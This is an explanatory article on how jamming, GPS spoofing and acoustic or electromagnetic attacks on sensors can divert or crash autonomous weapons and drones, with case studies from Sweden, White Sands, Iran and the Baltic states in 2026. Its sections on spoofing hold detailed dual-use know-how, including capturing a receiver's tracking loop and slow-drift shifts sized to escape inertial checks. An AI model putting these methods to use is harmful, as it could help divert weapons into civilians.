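# Attacks on the sensors of autonomous weapons and the risk of unintended strikes

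## How an autonomous weapon senses, decides and can be deceived

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It observes the world only through its sensors, which may include a satellite-navigation receiver, accelerometers, a camera, a radar or an infrared detector. Software uses the signals from these sensors to estimate the weapon's position, then to identify objects, and finally to select a target. An adversary who interferes with a sensor or this software can therefore change where the weapon goes and what it hits.

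Flares, chaff and decoys have drawn guided missiles off their targets for decades. But a person had picked the target for most of those missiles and knew roughly where it was. An autonomous weapon picks its target from the sensor data that an adversary is trying to falsify, and it can strike without anyone checking the choice.

### One mission, from launch to impact

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by on a radio link that stayed up throughout, but never took over. The drone was part of a programme by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors to develop cheap loitering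 munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack. Scaleout Systems, a company from Uppsala, supplied the software. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. BAE's own release doesn't mention the strike.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an engineering account with the vendor's own figures, is the best guide to how such a drone works internally. It describes a flight in Karlskoga on an airframe called the Airolit S1. Tom's Hardware treats that flight as a separate demonstration, so some details may not match the drone that dropped the explosive. The sequence of steps is much the same for any weapon of this kind.

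An autonomous weapon first has to know where it is. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, calculates position from timed satellite signals, which are so weak when they arrive that an adversary can jam or imitate them. Inertial navigation estimates position from measured acceleration and rotation, with an error that grows over time. A third method compares the camera's view of the ground with a stored map. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, describes using this method for a final correction. Scaleout says its own drone flies without "GPS-assisted handholding" but later lists GPS drift among the sources of error, so the drone evidently used satellite navigation to some extent.

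The weapon then searches an area with its seeker, the camera, radar, infrared or radio sensor it uses to find and follow a target. Scaleout's drone uses a camera. The MQ-20, a much larger jet-powered aircraft, used an infrared sensor to find a target in California in January 2026 and carried out a virtual strike on it, according to a manufacturer's statement reported in razomua.media's *MQ-20 Avenger autonomously intercepted a target*.

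Detection means noticing that something is there, and recognition means working out what it is. Scaleout's software does both in one pass. A small vision model examines about 30 frames a second and gives each object a box, a class and a confidence score. The classes in the test were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The drone travels about 67 centimetres between frames when flying at 20 metres a second. Models of this size run on a board that hobbyists can buy and have little in common with the large models behind chatbots. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of those large models in autonomous weapons.

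A camera gives the direction of an object but not its distance. Scaleout gets the distance from the pinhole camera model, which in its simplest form is

distance = f × H / h

where f is the focal length of the camera in pixels, H the real height of the object and h its height in the image in pixels. The drone measures h, but it cannot measure H, and takes it from stored knowledge about the class of object. If the real object is half as tall as the software assumes, it comes out twice as far away as it is. An error of recognition thus turns into an error of position. The software then adds the result to the drone's own position, so that any navigation error passes straight into the coordinates of the target.

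The software steadies the estimate by averaging successive frames, giving more weight to those with high confidence. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent for single frames, and 1 to 2 metres for the average. Averaging reduces errors that scatter around the truth, but not an error that shifts every frame the same way, as a false satellite position would.

Tracking means following the chosen object from frame to frame. When the vehicle drops out of sight, the drone flies to the vehicle's last known position and keeps looking. Once it detects the target again with confidence above a threshold, it steers by the live image, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second. Scaleout describes no check that the newly detected object is the original target, so the drone could presumably mistake a similar vehicle parked nearby for it.

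The drone scores every detected object with a weighted formula and targets the one with the highest score. It updates the scores continuously, so if a higher-scoring object comes into view during the flight, the drone can switch to it without operator input. People make the real decision to attack before the flight, when they choose the criteria and the area. At the end of the attack, a last sensor, the fuze, sets off the charge on contact or at a set distance. A drone that drops its explosive has to release it at the right moment, which also depends on knowing where the target is.

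Larger weapons carry more sensors and combine their readings into one estimate of where things are and what they are. This is called sensor fusion, and it helps against deception because one sensor can contradict another. Scaleout's account mentions a camera and GPS but no separate depth sensor. Having so few sensors keeps the drone cheap but leaves little to cross-check. The January flight is good evidence that a small machine can go through the whole chain. However, neither the company nor the two press reports describe anyone trying to jam or deceive the drone, so the flight doesn't show how it behaves when an adversary interferes.

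### Who chooses the target

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The current version, from January 2023, expressly covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023).

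Many writers prefer to describe human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets alone while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches the first of these to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons and the last to full autonomy, though the match is loose. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticizes the interchangeable use of such terms, since some describe what a machine can do and others describe what a military permits. The Swedish drone's test, for example, had a human on the loop because a pilot watched through a live link. But Scaleout built the software to do the same with no link, and the drone was an autonomous weapon in either case.

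A weapon's mission control consists of the people and systems outside the weapon that follow its mission and may be able to stop it. Mission control may be unable to reach the weapon for most of the flight.

Autonomous weapons in this sense are older than the current wave of AI. Israel has fielded the Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar emissions, since the 1990s. According to TechRadar, it can detect and attack radars whose locations were unknown at launch. Its seeker is a radio receiver that identifies targets by matching received signals to the kind that hostile radars emit. The receiver can detect a transmission and its direction, but not what else is at the transmitter's location.

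Two other kinds of drone look similar from the outside. One is the pre-programmed strike drone. A person chooses the target's coordinates, and the drone flies itself there. Many of the long-range drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine work this way.

Drones with "target lock" are now common on the Ukrainian side. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying Business Insider, a person picks a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. If jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone still finishes the attack. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal and can lose the satellite when it dives steeply. The US classes such weapons as semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains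 that this category includes "fire and forget" munitions. A 2012 Department of Defense directive required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its link, it must not select a target that no authorised person had chosen. Some makers are stricter. Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian firm Origin Robotics, destroys itself when the link breaks.

These kinds overlap. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones by truck to within reach of Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukrainian officials said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. People had planned the route and knew what was on the airfields, but the last step sounds much like what an autonomous weapon does.

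Most of what is known about sensor attacks in the field comes from pre-programmed drones and from drones that a person aims using target lock. Pre-programmed drones show what happens when an adversary interferes with navigation, and drones with target lock provide some evidence about lost links and tracking. Neither kind shows how a weapon chooses between targets while someone feeds it false data. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system on the battlefield still has a human in the loop to a considerable degree. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development.

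The main claim to the contrary comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he says that around mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without a human taking part in the final decision. An earlier Small Wars Journal item, *Line Crossed?* (2026), cites a New Scientist report that two Russian soldiers died. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed any of this and maintains that it fields no such weapons, but it may do so soon. In Ukrainian trials of AI-guided drones, systems from six of seven companies passed and were recommended for procurement, according to the OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). However, "AI-guided" is a broad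 term that would also cover target lock.

### Jamming, spoofing and data corruption

Jamming floods a sensor or radio receiver with noise so that it produces nothing useful. Spoofing feeds a sensor a counterfeit signal that is processed as real. Data corruption alters the software, stored data or messages used to interpret sensor signals. Against a drone like Scaleout's, glare that washes out the camera image would be jamming, and a dummy launcher would be spoofing. Changing the stored height of a launcher would be data corruption, and the drone would miscalculate every distance to a launcher even though its camera still worked.

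The practical difference is whether the weapon can detect the attack. A receiver flooded with noise has clearly lost its signal, so designers can program the weapon to switch to inertial navigation, turn back or self-destruct. A spoofed receiver gives false readings that look normal, and corrupted data may show no sign of tampering. Adversarial patterns, which are visible designs made to cause errors in a machine-learning vision system, fit these categories poorly because the camera records the pattern accurately and the error occurs in the model that interprets the image. Most people would still count them as a way of spoofing the seeker.

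Jamming is a form of electronic warfare, the contest over radio, radar and the rest of the electromagnetic spectrum, while malicious code in a weapon's software is a form of cyber-attack. The classification of spoofing is disputed. Some people classify attacks by how they enter a system, and they call a false satellite signal electronic warfare because it enters through an antenna as a radio wave. Others classify attacks by what changes inside the machine, and they call the same signal a cyber-attack because a computer ends up working with forged data. A forged command sent over a drone's radio link raises the same question. The answer matters to institutions because electronic warfare and cyber operations often fall to different units under different legal authorities. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which aimed to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", avoided choosing.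 Its list of possible causes, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of industry, with jamming and spoofing listed separately. A workable test is whether the false information came in through the sensor or entered the system behind it, because the two call for different defences.

An adversary cannot jam a control link that a weapon does not use, which is a large part of why armies want autonomous weapons. But removing the link also removes the person who might have noticed that something was wrong, and the weapon's other sensors can still be attacked. Its satellite receiver still takes in outside signals, and its seeker is not immune either. TechRadar calls a drone that needs no link to its operator "essentially immune to jamming", and an expert in the UNN article goes further, saying that electronic warfare cannot, in a certain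 sense, confuse a drone equipped with AI. These claims hold for the control link, but not for the satellite receiver or the seeker.

### What a sensor attack can lead to

A weapon with a deceived sensor may miss, crash or hit something else. It may also abort, if its designers gave it a way to recognise the problem and a safe way to respond. Only hitting something else is an inadvertent strike, an attack on something that the weapon's user did not intend to attack.

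A crash and an inadvertent strike have different causes, even though an armed drone that falls on a house may kill the people inside, and the difference doesn't matter to them. A crash happens because something stopped working. In an inadvertent strike, the drone may work correctly throughout, navigating, finding an object, scoring it, tracking it and hitting it accurately, but using false data.

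A defender who jams an incoming weapon usually hopes for one of the first three results, and jamming often produces one because it takes information away. Spoofing and data corruption replace it with false information and leave the weapon able to carry on, so the fourth result seems more likely with them. This is at most a tendency, because jamming can also lead to the fourth result. A weapon that loses its satellite signal and drifts on inertial navigation can start its search over the wrong ground and find a vehicle there that resembles its intended target. Another expert in the UNN article describes a similar risk with a hypothetical drone that has to fly 200 kilometres on its own, warning that an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

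## Jamming and spoofing a weapon's navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver works out where it is by measuring how long radio signals take to reach it. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time together with its own position. GPS satellites orbit at an altitude of about 20,000 kilometres, so a signal from directly overhead arrives after about 67 milliseconds. Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. Three such distances would fix a point near the ground if the receiver had a perfect clock, but it has a cheap one, and an error of a millionth of a second in that clock changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite. For each satellite it has an equation of the form

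measured distance = true distance + c × b

where c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. Four equations are enough to find three coordinates and b. Anyone who can change the measured arrival times can change the computed position, the computed time or both.

### Why the signals are easy to drown or imitate

Satellite navigation signals travel 20,000 kilometres and arrive weaker than the background noise in the receiver. The receiver finds them by searching the noise for a known code that each satellite repeats. A jammer adds enough noise to make the search fail. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, compares this to shouting over the real signal. He describes an alleged Russian network meant mainly to protect strategic sites from drones, with small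 jammers on mobile-phone towers that each cover a radius of about 25 kilometres. Jamming at longer range takes more power, and also a higher mast because the Earth's curvature blocks the signal.

Gorman (2025), in *Building a layered, aware PNT architecture for the modern battlespace* (PNT means position, navigation and timing), reports on jamming at the front in Ukraine. His company, Zephr, which sells navigation technology, worked with a Ukrainian drone unit to record satellite signals near Donetsk, using Android phones on vehicles, drones and fixed sites. Russian jammers often flooded all the main GPS frequency bands at once, so switching bands didn't help a receiver. Jamming also occurs beyond the front. Antena 3's *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (2026) describes a map for 3 November 2026 that shows interference along NATO's eastern borders from the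 Baltic to the Black Sea.

Civil GPS signals can be imitated because their codes are public. Todd Humphreys, who directs the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas, told a U.S. House subcommittee in July 2012 that these signals are like Monopoly money because they have a detailed structure but no protection against forgery. The U.S. military has its own encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge.

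### How a counterfeit signal takes over

To stay locked on to a satellite, a receiver slides its own copy of the satellite's code back and forth in time to find the delay at which the two match best. The match peaks sharply at the correct delay, and a tracking loop follows the peak as it moves. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how a spoofer can capture this loop. The counterfeit signal starts very weak and lined up with the real one, so the two peaks coincide. The attacker then makes the counterfeit slightly stronger than the real signal and gradually shifts its timing. The loop follows the stronger peak, and the computed position moves with it. The receiver never loses its lock, so it has no obvious fault to report.

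A cruder attack begins with jamming. OKO.press' *Elektroniczne ataki z Królewca. „Spoofing GPS” to nowa forma hybrydowej agresji Kremla* quotes The Telegraph's account of how Russia does this to Ukrainian drones. A burst of noise cuts the receiver off from the satellites, and the receiver then searches for a signal and locks on to a false one that is stronger than any of the real ones. This can leave a gap in the data and a sudden jump in position, which software could detect if it were designed to check for them.

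Many receivers make one check, comparing the satellites with each other and discarding any whose distance doesn't fit the rest. The drone that Humphreys' team later captured had this check, but it didn't prevent the capture because a spoofer forges the whole set of signals, which all agree with each other.

If one transmitter sends the whole set of forged signals, every receiver in range ends up with the same false position. A receiver one kilometre further from the transmitter gets every signal about 3.3 microseconds later. In the equations above, this shared delay changes only the clock error b, not the position. Ten drones spread over a valley would all compute the same wrong location, as would any ship or airliner that locked on to the signals. *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026) cites a UN Institute for Disarmament Research estimate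 that GPS spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024.

### False time

A receiver that solves for its clock error can also provide the exact time, and many systems use GPS mainly as a clock. Humphreys told the House subcommittee that his laboratory had spoofed the time in an instrument that monitors power grids. The shift in time caused a proportional error in the instrument's measurements of electrical phase, which could lead an automatic control system to shut down generators unnecessarily.

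A weapon matches readings from different sensors by time. If a drone is flying at 50 metres a second and the clocks in its camera and navigation system differ by half a second, it will pair each image with a position 25 metres from where the camera took it, and the coordinates of anything in the image will be wrong.

A larger jump in time can crash the software. A program might calculate speed by dividing the distance covered by the time since the last reading. If false time makes that interval zero, the program tries to divide by zero and may stop unless a programmer has provided for this. If the clock jumps backwards, the program gets a negative interval and a speed in the wrong direction. If it jumps forwards, the program may discard every message as out of date. The usual protection is to run flight control from an internal clock that can only move forward and to use satellite time for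 less urgent jobs. Crashes are plausible given how such programs work, though Humphreys' experiments produced only wrong measurements. It's hard to say how many weapons are at risk, because their makers seldom publish how much the software depends on satellite time.

### Why a weapon moves opposite to the error

A spoofer changes only the computed position. The autopilot then does the steering, and it steers the opposite way. Suppose that a drone is on its planned route and a false signal moves its computed position 100 metres to the east. The autopilot turns west until the computed position is back on the route, by which time the drone is really 100 metres west of it. As long as the autopilot follows the satellite position closely,

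true position = planned position − false shift

Humphreys showed the subcommittee an animation in which a "ghost" aircraft, marking the computed position, lined up with its destination while the real aircraft flew somewhere else. Mission control would also see the ghost if its map relied on the position the drone reported.

The shift can grow slowly enough to escape notice. An attacker might make the computed position accelerate sideways by a = 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. After a time t the path has shifted by

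½at² = ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres

for t = 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The shift is only 18 metres after the first minute and 450 metres after five, but the last minute alone adds more than 340 metres. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in that time, and the attacker has to keep control of its receiver throughout. Humphreys put the possible range of a spoofer at several tens of kilometres, so this is feasible on paper, though his own test was over a much shorter distance.

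A drone's accelerometers could in principle expose the deception, because they measure the real sideways motion while the satellite signal shows none. But cheap accelerometers are inaccurate. Humphreys estimated that a false acceleration of 0.5 m/s² might escape detection in a small drone, and 0.1 m/s² in a larger aircraft with better sensors. The acceleration in the example is a tenth of the lower figure. Navigation software also routinely uses satellite positions to estimate each accelerometer's constant error and subtract it. A steady false acceleration looks like such an error, so the software may adjust a working accelerometer's readings to match the forged signal. If the satellite signal then disappears, the drone continues on inertial navigation with the wrong correction.

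If spoofing shifts a pre-programmed strike drone's calculated position 1.8 kilometres to the east, the drone will hit 1.8 kilometres west of its target. The defender chooses the shift but cannot know what stands at the new point of impact without knowing the target. An autonomous weapon that searches for its target would instead begin its search in the wrong place.

Many spoofers broadcast one fixed position instead of shifting it gradually. The computed position then stays the same however far the drone flies. In the simplest case, the autopilot keeps to the direction from the false position to the target, and the drone can fly on long after it should have arrived. According to OKO.press, spoofing probably caused Ukrainian drones to stray into Finland and the Baltic states in 2026.

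### Capturing a drone in Texas and New Mexico

The Texas laboratory tested these ideas on a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about five feet long, of a type police forces used. Its navigation software combined a civil GPS receiver with an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors. In June 2012, after a trial on the university campus, the team took the drone to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security.

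The drone, a Hornet Mini, hovered less than 20 metres above the desert while the team transmitted counterfeit GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. Once the signals had captured the receiver, the team made the drone appear to be rising, and the autopilot responded by descending. A safety pilot took over at a height of about three metres to prevent a crash. Shepard and colleagues noticed that the drone used its altimeter instead of GPS for height, but still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its height between altimeter readings, which was enough to make it descend. A system that ignores one GPS measurement can therefore still be misled by another from the same signal.

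The team achieved what it called short-term control in three dimensions across the two sites. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* presented the work as the first unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by spoofing its GPS. I don't think anyone seriously doubts now that this is possible.

 

Once a spoofer has captured the receiver, the autopilot can no longer correct the drone's course, so the attacker has to. The attacker must know the drone's true position in real time to within a few metres, and have a good guess at how the autopilot will react and where it is trying to go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that making a drone crash is fairly easy, but fine control is difficult. The test was also limited in that the target was hovering in clear view and using only civil signals. Shepard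 and colleagues say it was in its stock configuration, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the White Sands target as "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The team expected a drone to be much harder to capture if it could detect spoofing and then switch to a mode that works without GPS.

### Did Iran spoof the RQ-170?

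In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's communication links, which made it fly home on autopilot using GPS alone. He claimed that Iran then spoofed the GPS signals so that the drone landed in Iran while its computed position was near its base in Afghanistan.

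Shepard and colleagues call the claim "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They also mention some experts' suggestion that, if the drone was programmed to switch to civil GPS when it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged the civil ones. No public evidence shows that the RQ-170 worked like this. The White Sands test doesn't settle the matter either, since bringing a hovering helicopter down is much easier than landing a large aircraft nearly intact. A malfunction followed by a rough landing could have left the drone in a similar state. The claim remains unproven, but the suggested method is a real design risk for any weapon, because a secure signal offers little protection if an adversary can jam it and make the weapon switch to an insecure one.

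### Attacks on motion sensors

Motion sensors don't need an outside signal, but an adversary can still disturb them. Small drones use gyroscopes on silicon chips, each with a tiny vibrating weight. When the drone turns, the weight shifts sideways, and the chip measures the shift. Sound at the weight's natural frequency can also move it, causing the chip to register a rotation that isn't happening.

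*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) reports that sound disturbed seven of the 15 types of gyroscope tested. The researchers then attached a small loudspeaker to each of two drones, 10 centimetres above the gyroscope. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software passed the gyroscope's readings to the motors without checking them, so the motors swung between their highest and lowest speeds. The other drone kept flying because the sound affected only the gyroscope's heading axis, and a magnetometer also measured heading.

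A loudspeaker fixed to the drone is far from a practical weapon. Son and colleagues calculated that a much more powerful source might work from about 37 metres, but they did not test one. Foam or a compact casing around the chip also weakens the effect. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same laboratory, examines how a drone can recover from such an attack.

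In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, another group at the laboratory (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2023) attacked the wiring between the motion sensors and the flight controller, using electromagnetic interference (EMI) to corrupt the data it carries. The controller's circuit board picks up the radio waves like an antenna. This can corrupt the gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer readings together, so the magnetometer that saved one of the drones in the sound experiment would not help. In a simulation, a drone hovering at 5.6 metres hit the ground in just over a second. With a real drone, the motor commands became erratic within 0.025 seconds, before the published recovery methods the team considered could react.

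The team reports crashing drones "from several meters away", but it attacked the real drone from at most 2.4 metres, while the drone hovered in a test frame that kept it from falling. The team estimated that an attack on common commercial flight controllers from 100 metres would take well over a hundred kilowatts, and it did no long-range test. *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, a note on the experiments, explains that rules on radio emissions required the team to work in a shielded room. The room blocked GPS, which one of the drones needed to hover.

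These attacks mostly cause crashes rather than diversions. A multicopter needs accurate gyroscope readings many times a second to stay upright, so random errors tip it over before it can fly far off course. To divert it, an attacker would need to create a small, steady error that didn't upset its balance. This might be possible with very fine control over the interference, but neither the 2015 nor the 2023 experiments achieved it. Both used multicopters, and a fixed-wing strike drone might behave differently because it is naturally more stable.

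### What can replace satellite navigation

Encrypted military signals are the most direct defense against spoofing. Their codes depend on a secret key, so an adversary without it cannot generate a convincing forgery from scratch. The adversary can still record the real signals and rebroadcast them after a delay, which shifts the measured distances without breaking the encryption. Encryption also does little against jamming. Military GPS signals share frequency bands with civil signals, and the broadband noise that Gorman recorded in Ukraine covers those bands. A military may also be reluctant to load the keys into thousands of cheap drones, some of which will come down in enemy territory.

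A directional antenna helps protect a weapon against jamming by combining several small antennas so that signals from a chosen direction cancel out. Most jammers are on the ground and the satellites are overhead, so the antenna can suppress the jamming and still receive the satellite signals. It works against a spoofer on the ground for the same reason. However, an array of n antennas can cancel at most n − 1 separate sources, so an adversary can defeat it by spreading out enough jammers. A jammer on an aircraft above the weapon is also hard to counter, because cancelling signals from its direction may cancel some satellite signals too. The extra antennas add weight and cost, which matters most on the cheapest drones.

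Inertial navigation is immune to radio jamming and spoofing, at least when no satellite signal is correcting it. Its weakness is drift, because small sensor errors build up over time. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the computed position about 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes. A sensor with a tenth of that error reduces the drift to about 180 metres, but it costs more. Airliners and many expensive missiles carry good inertial systems. On a cheap drone flying for several hours, inertial navigation can cover a gap in satellite reception but can't replace satellite navigation for the whole flight.

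Matching camera images to a stored map can correct the drift. The software compares the ground below with satellite or aerial photographs, finds the place that fits best and resets the computed position. This method needs no radio signal, and its error doesn't accumulate with time, but the camera must see recognisable ground. Cloud, fog and darkness can prevent a match, although an infrared camera helps at night. Open water and large uniform fields have few features to match, and snow or shelling can make familiar ground look different from the map. The software usually searches only around the drone's estimated position, so if the drone has already drifted too far, the software may find no match or match the image to a similar-looking road junction in the wrong place. An adversary could make such errors more likely with smoke or camouflage.

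Gorman concludes that no single technology can substitute for GPS and recommends combining several. His company has an interest in selling some of them, but the failures described above support his conclusion. For example, inertial navigation can guide a drone through cloud until the ground is visible again, and the camera can then be used to correct the drift. The combination's reliability depends on how the software weights each sensor. If it gives satellite positions too much weight, a spoofer can corrupt the other estimates as well.

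Gaur reports that militaries are also responding to jamming by building AI into drones so that the drones can navigate and select targets without radio links. These drones depend more on their cameras to find their way and decide what to attack.

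## Strike drones diverted into the Baltic states in 2026

In 2026 Ukraine sent thousands of long-range drones against Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, and a few dozen of them ended up over NATO countries. Ukraine and Lithuania blame Russian electronic warfare for diverting them. The drones were pre-programmed and did not choose their own targets.

The two main target ports are close to other countries, so there is little room for error. Ust-Luga is about 30 kilometres from Estonia, and a drone has to fly more than 800 kilometres from Ukraine to reach it. Primorsk is close to Finland. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, Ukraine stepped up these attacks because the war in Iran had raised the price of oil and therefore Russia's income.

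### From the first strays to December 2026

Stray drones had crossed NATO's borders before 2026. In September 2024 one Russian drone crashed near Rēzekne in eastern Latvia and another flew into Romania. NATO and the Latvian military saw no sign that either incursion was intentional, according to TRT Global's *Two NATO members say Russian drones violated their airspace*. The first Ukrainian drone strayed into Estonia in August 2025, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw.

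Poland had a much larger incursion on 10 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered its airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Poland shot some of them down, and NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its eastern border. UNITED24 Media's *Estonia Responds to Russian Airspace Violations With Unplanned Military Drills* reports that Andrus Merilo, who commands Estonia's armed forces, said electronic interference could explain one aircraft leaving its course, but distinguished that from the arrival of dozens.

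The 2026 incidents began on 23 March, when a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania without appearing on Lithuanian radar. Two days later Ukrainian drones set the Ust-Luga oil terminal on fire. The same night, a drone hit a chimney at the Auvere power plant in Estonia, about 45 kilometres from Ust-Luga, and another exploded in Latvia. The Straits Times' *Stray drones put Baltic states in crossfire of Ukraine conflict* reports no injuries from the three incidents in the Baltic states. On 29 March a Ukrainian drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026).

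On 7 May two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace. At least one hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, and damaged four empty oil tanks. Nobody was hurt. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that Latvia's prime minister, Evika Siliņa, then told her defence minister, Andris Sprūds, that he had lost her trust. He resigned on 10 May. Siliņa then lost her coalition's majority and resigned a few days later, bringing down the government.

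On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a training flight shot down a drone over southern Estonia with a single missile. It was the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day an unidentified drone forced people in Vilnius into underground car parks, closed the airport and cleared parliament. Fighter jets escorted the drone before the Lithuanian military lost track of it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أوروبا تواجه مشكلة المسيّرات الأوكرانية مع استهداف كييف للأراضي الروسية*. This evidence does not establish whose drone it was, although the Vilnius alert often appears in lists of Ukrainian drones that Russia diverted.

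At the end of May a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, a NATO country, and wounded two people. Defense News reports that Romanian pilots had permission to shoot it down but could not do so without endangering civilians. There is no reported evidence that spoofing sent the drone there.

The incursions continued through the autumn. On the night of 11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). One crossed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in turn. NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania that night and failed (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*). On 27 November another drone briefly entered Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone that returned without identifying the intruder (Cole,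 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

The fullest count comes from Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, a former commander of its armed forces. In ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), published at the start of December, he says 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days that year. Most stayed for only minutes. Six came down in Estonia, including the one the F-16 shot down.

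### The transmitters in Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, told Reuters in May 2026 that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas there, up from three at the start of 2025, and that they could reach 450 kilometres. According to Babel, a Ukrainian outlet that relayed the interview, he said the affected area covered the Baltic states, most of Poland and parts of Finland, Sweden and Belarus. He also said that interference surged most often while Ukrainian drones were attacking Russia.

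These figures come from one official, and the published reports don't explain how the regulator arrived at them. It may have located each antenna by measuring its signals, or relied on satellite photographs or intelligence. The reports also don't say whether several antennas at one site count separately, or how high a receiver must be for the 450 kilometres to apply.

The height matters a great deal because the Earth's curvature limits the range. A common approximation for the greatest distance at which two antennas can "see" each other is

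d ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

with d in kilometres and the heights h₁ and h₂ in metres. For a transmitter 100 metres above the ground and an airliner at 10,000 metres, the formula gives 451 kilometres, almost exactly the Lithuanian figure. For a drone flying at 100 metres it gives 82. The regulator's figure may well describe interference with airliners. Drones on these raids fly low to avoid radar, and a low drone would have to pass much closer to Kaliningrad to receive the same signal.

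The drones hit Rēzekne, roughly 500 kilometres from Kaliningrad's coast, and Auvere, roughly 700 kilometres away. Both are out of range of transmitters there, even by the Lithuanian figure. The drones could have gone off course earlier, but these distances don't fit well with the usual explanation that transmitters in Kaliningrad took control of them. Transmitters in western Russia, near the drones' route or around the ports, are a more likely cause.

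Independent research supports part of the Lithuanian account. A team from Gdynia Maritime University in Poland and the University of Colorado traced interference to two places on Kaliningrad's coast, near the town of Okunevo and beside the naval base at Baltiysk. Both are within a kilometre of known Russian electronic-warfare sites. According to UNITED24 Media's *Baltic GPS Disruption Reportedly Traced to Russian Electronic Warfare Sites*, the team located the sources by analysing disturbances in the satellite signals that hundreds of aircraft and ships received, including small errors in arrival times. The team also traced interference to the St Petersburg region, which is much closer than Kaliningrad to Ust-Luga and Primorsk.

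That work is good evidence that Russian military sites transmit the interference. But the results came out in mid-2025, before most of the antennas in the Lithuanian count existed, so they can't confirm its figure of 36. They also describe signals received by ships and aircraft, and no one has published a recording of the signals a stray drone received.

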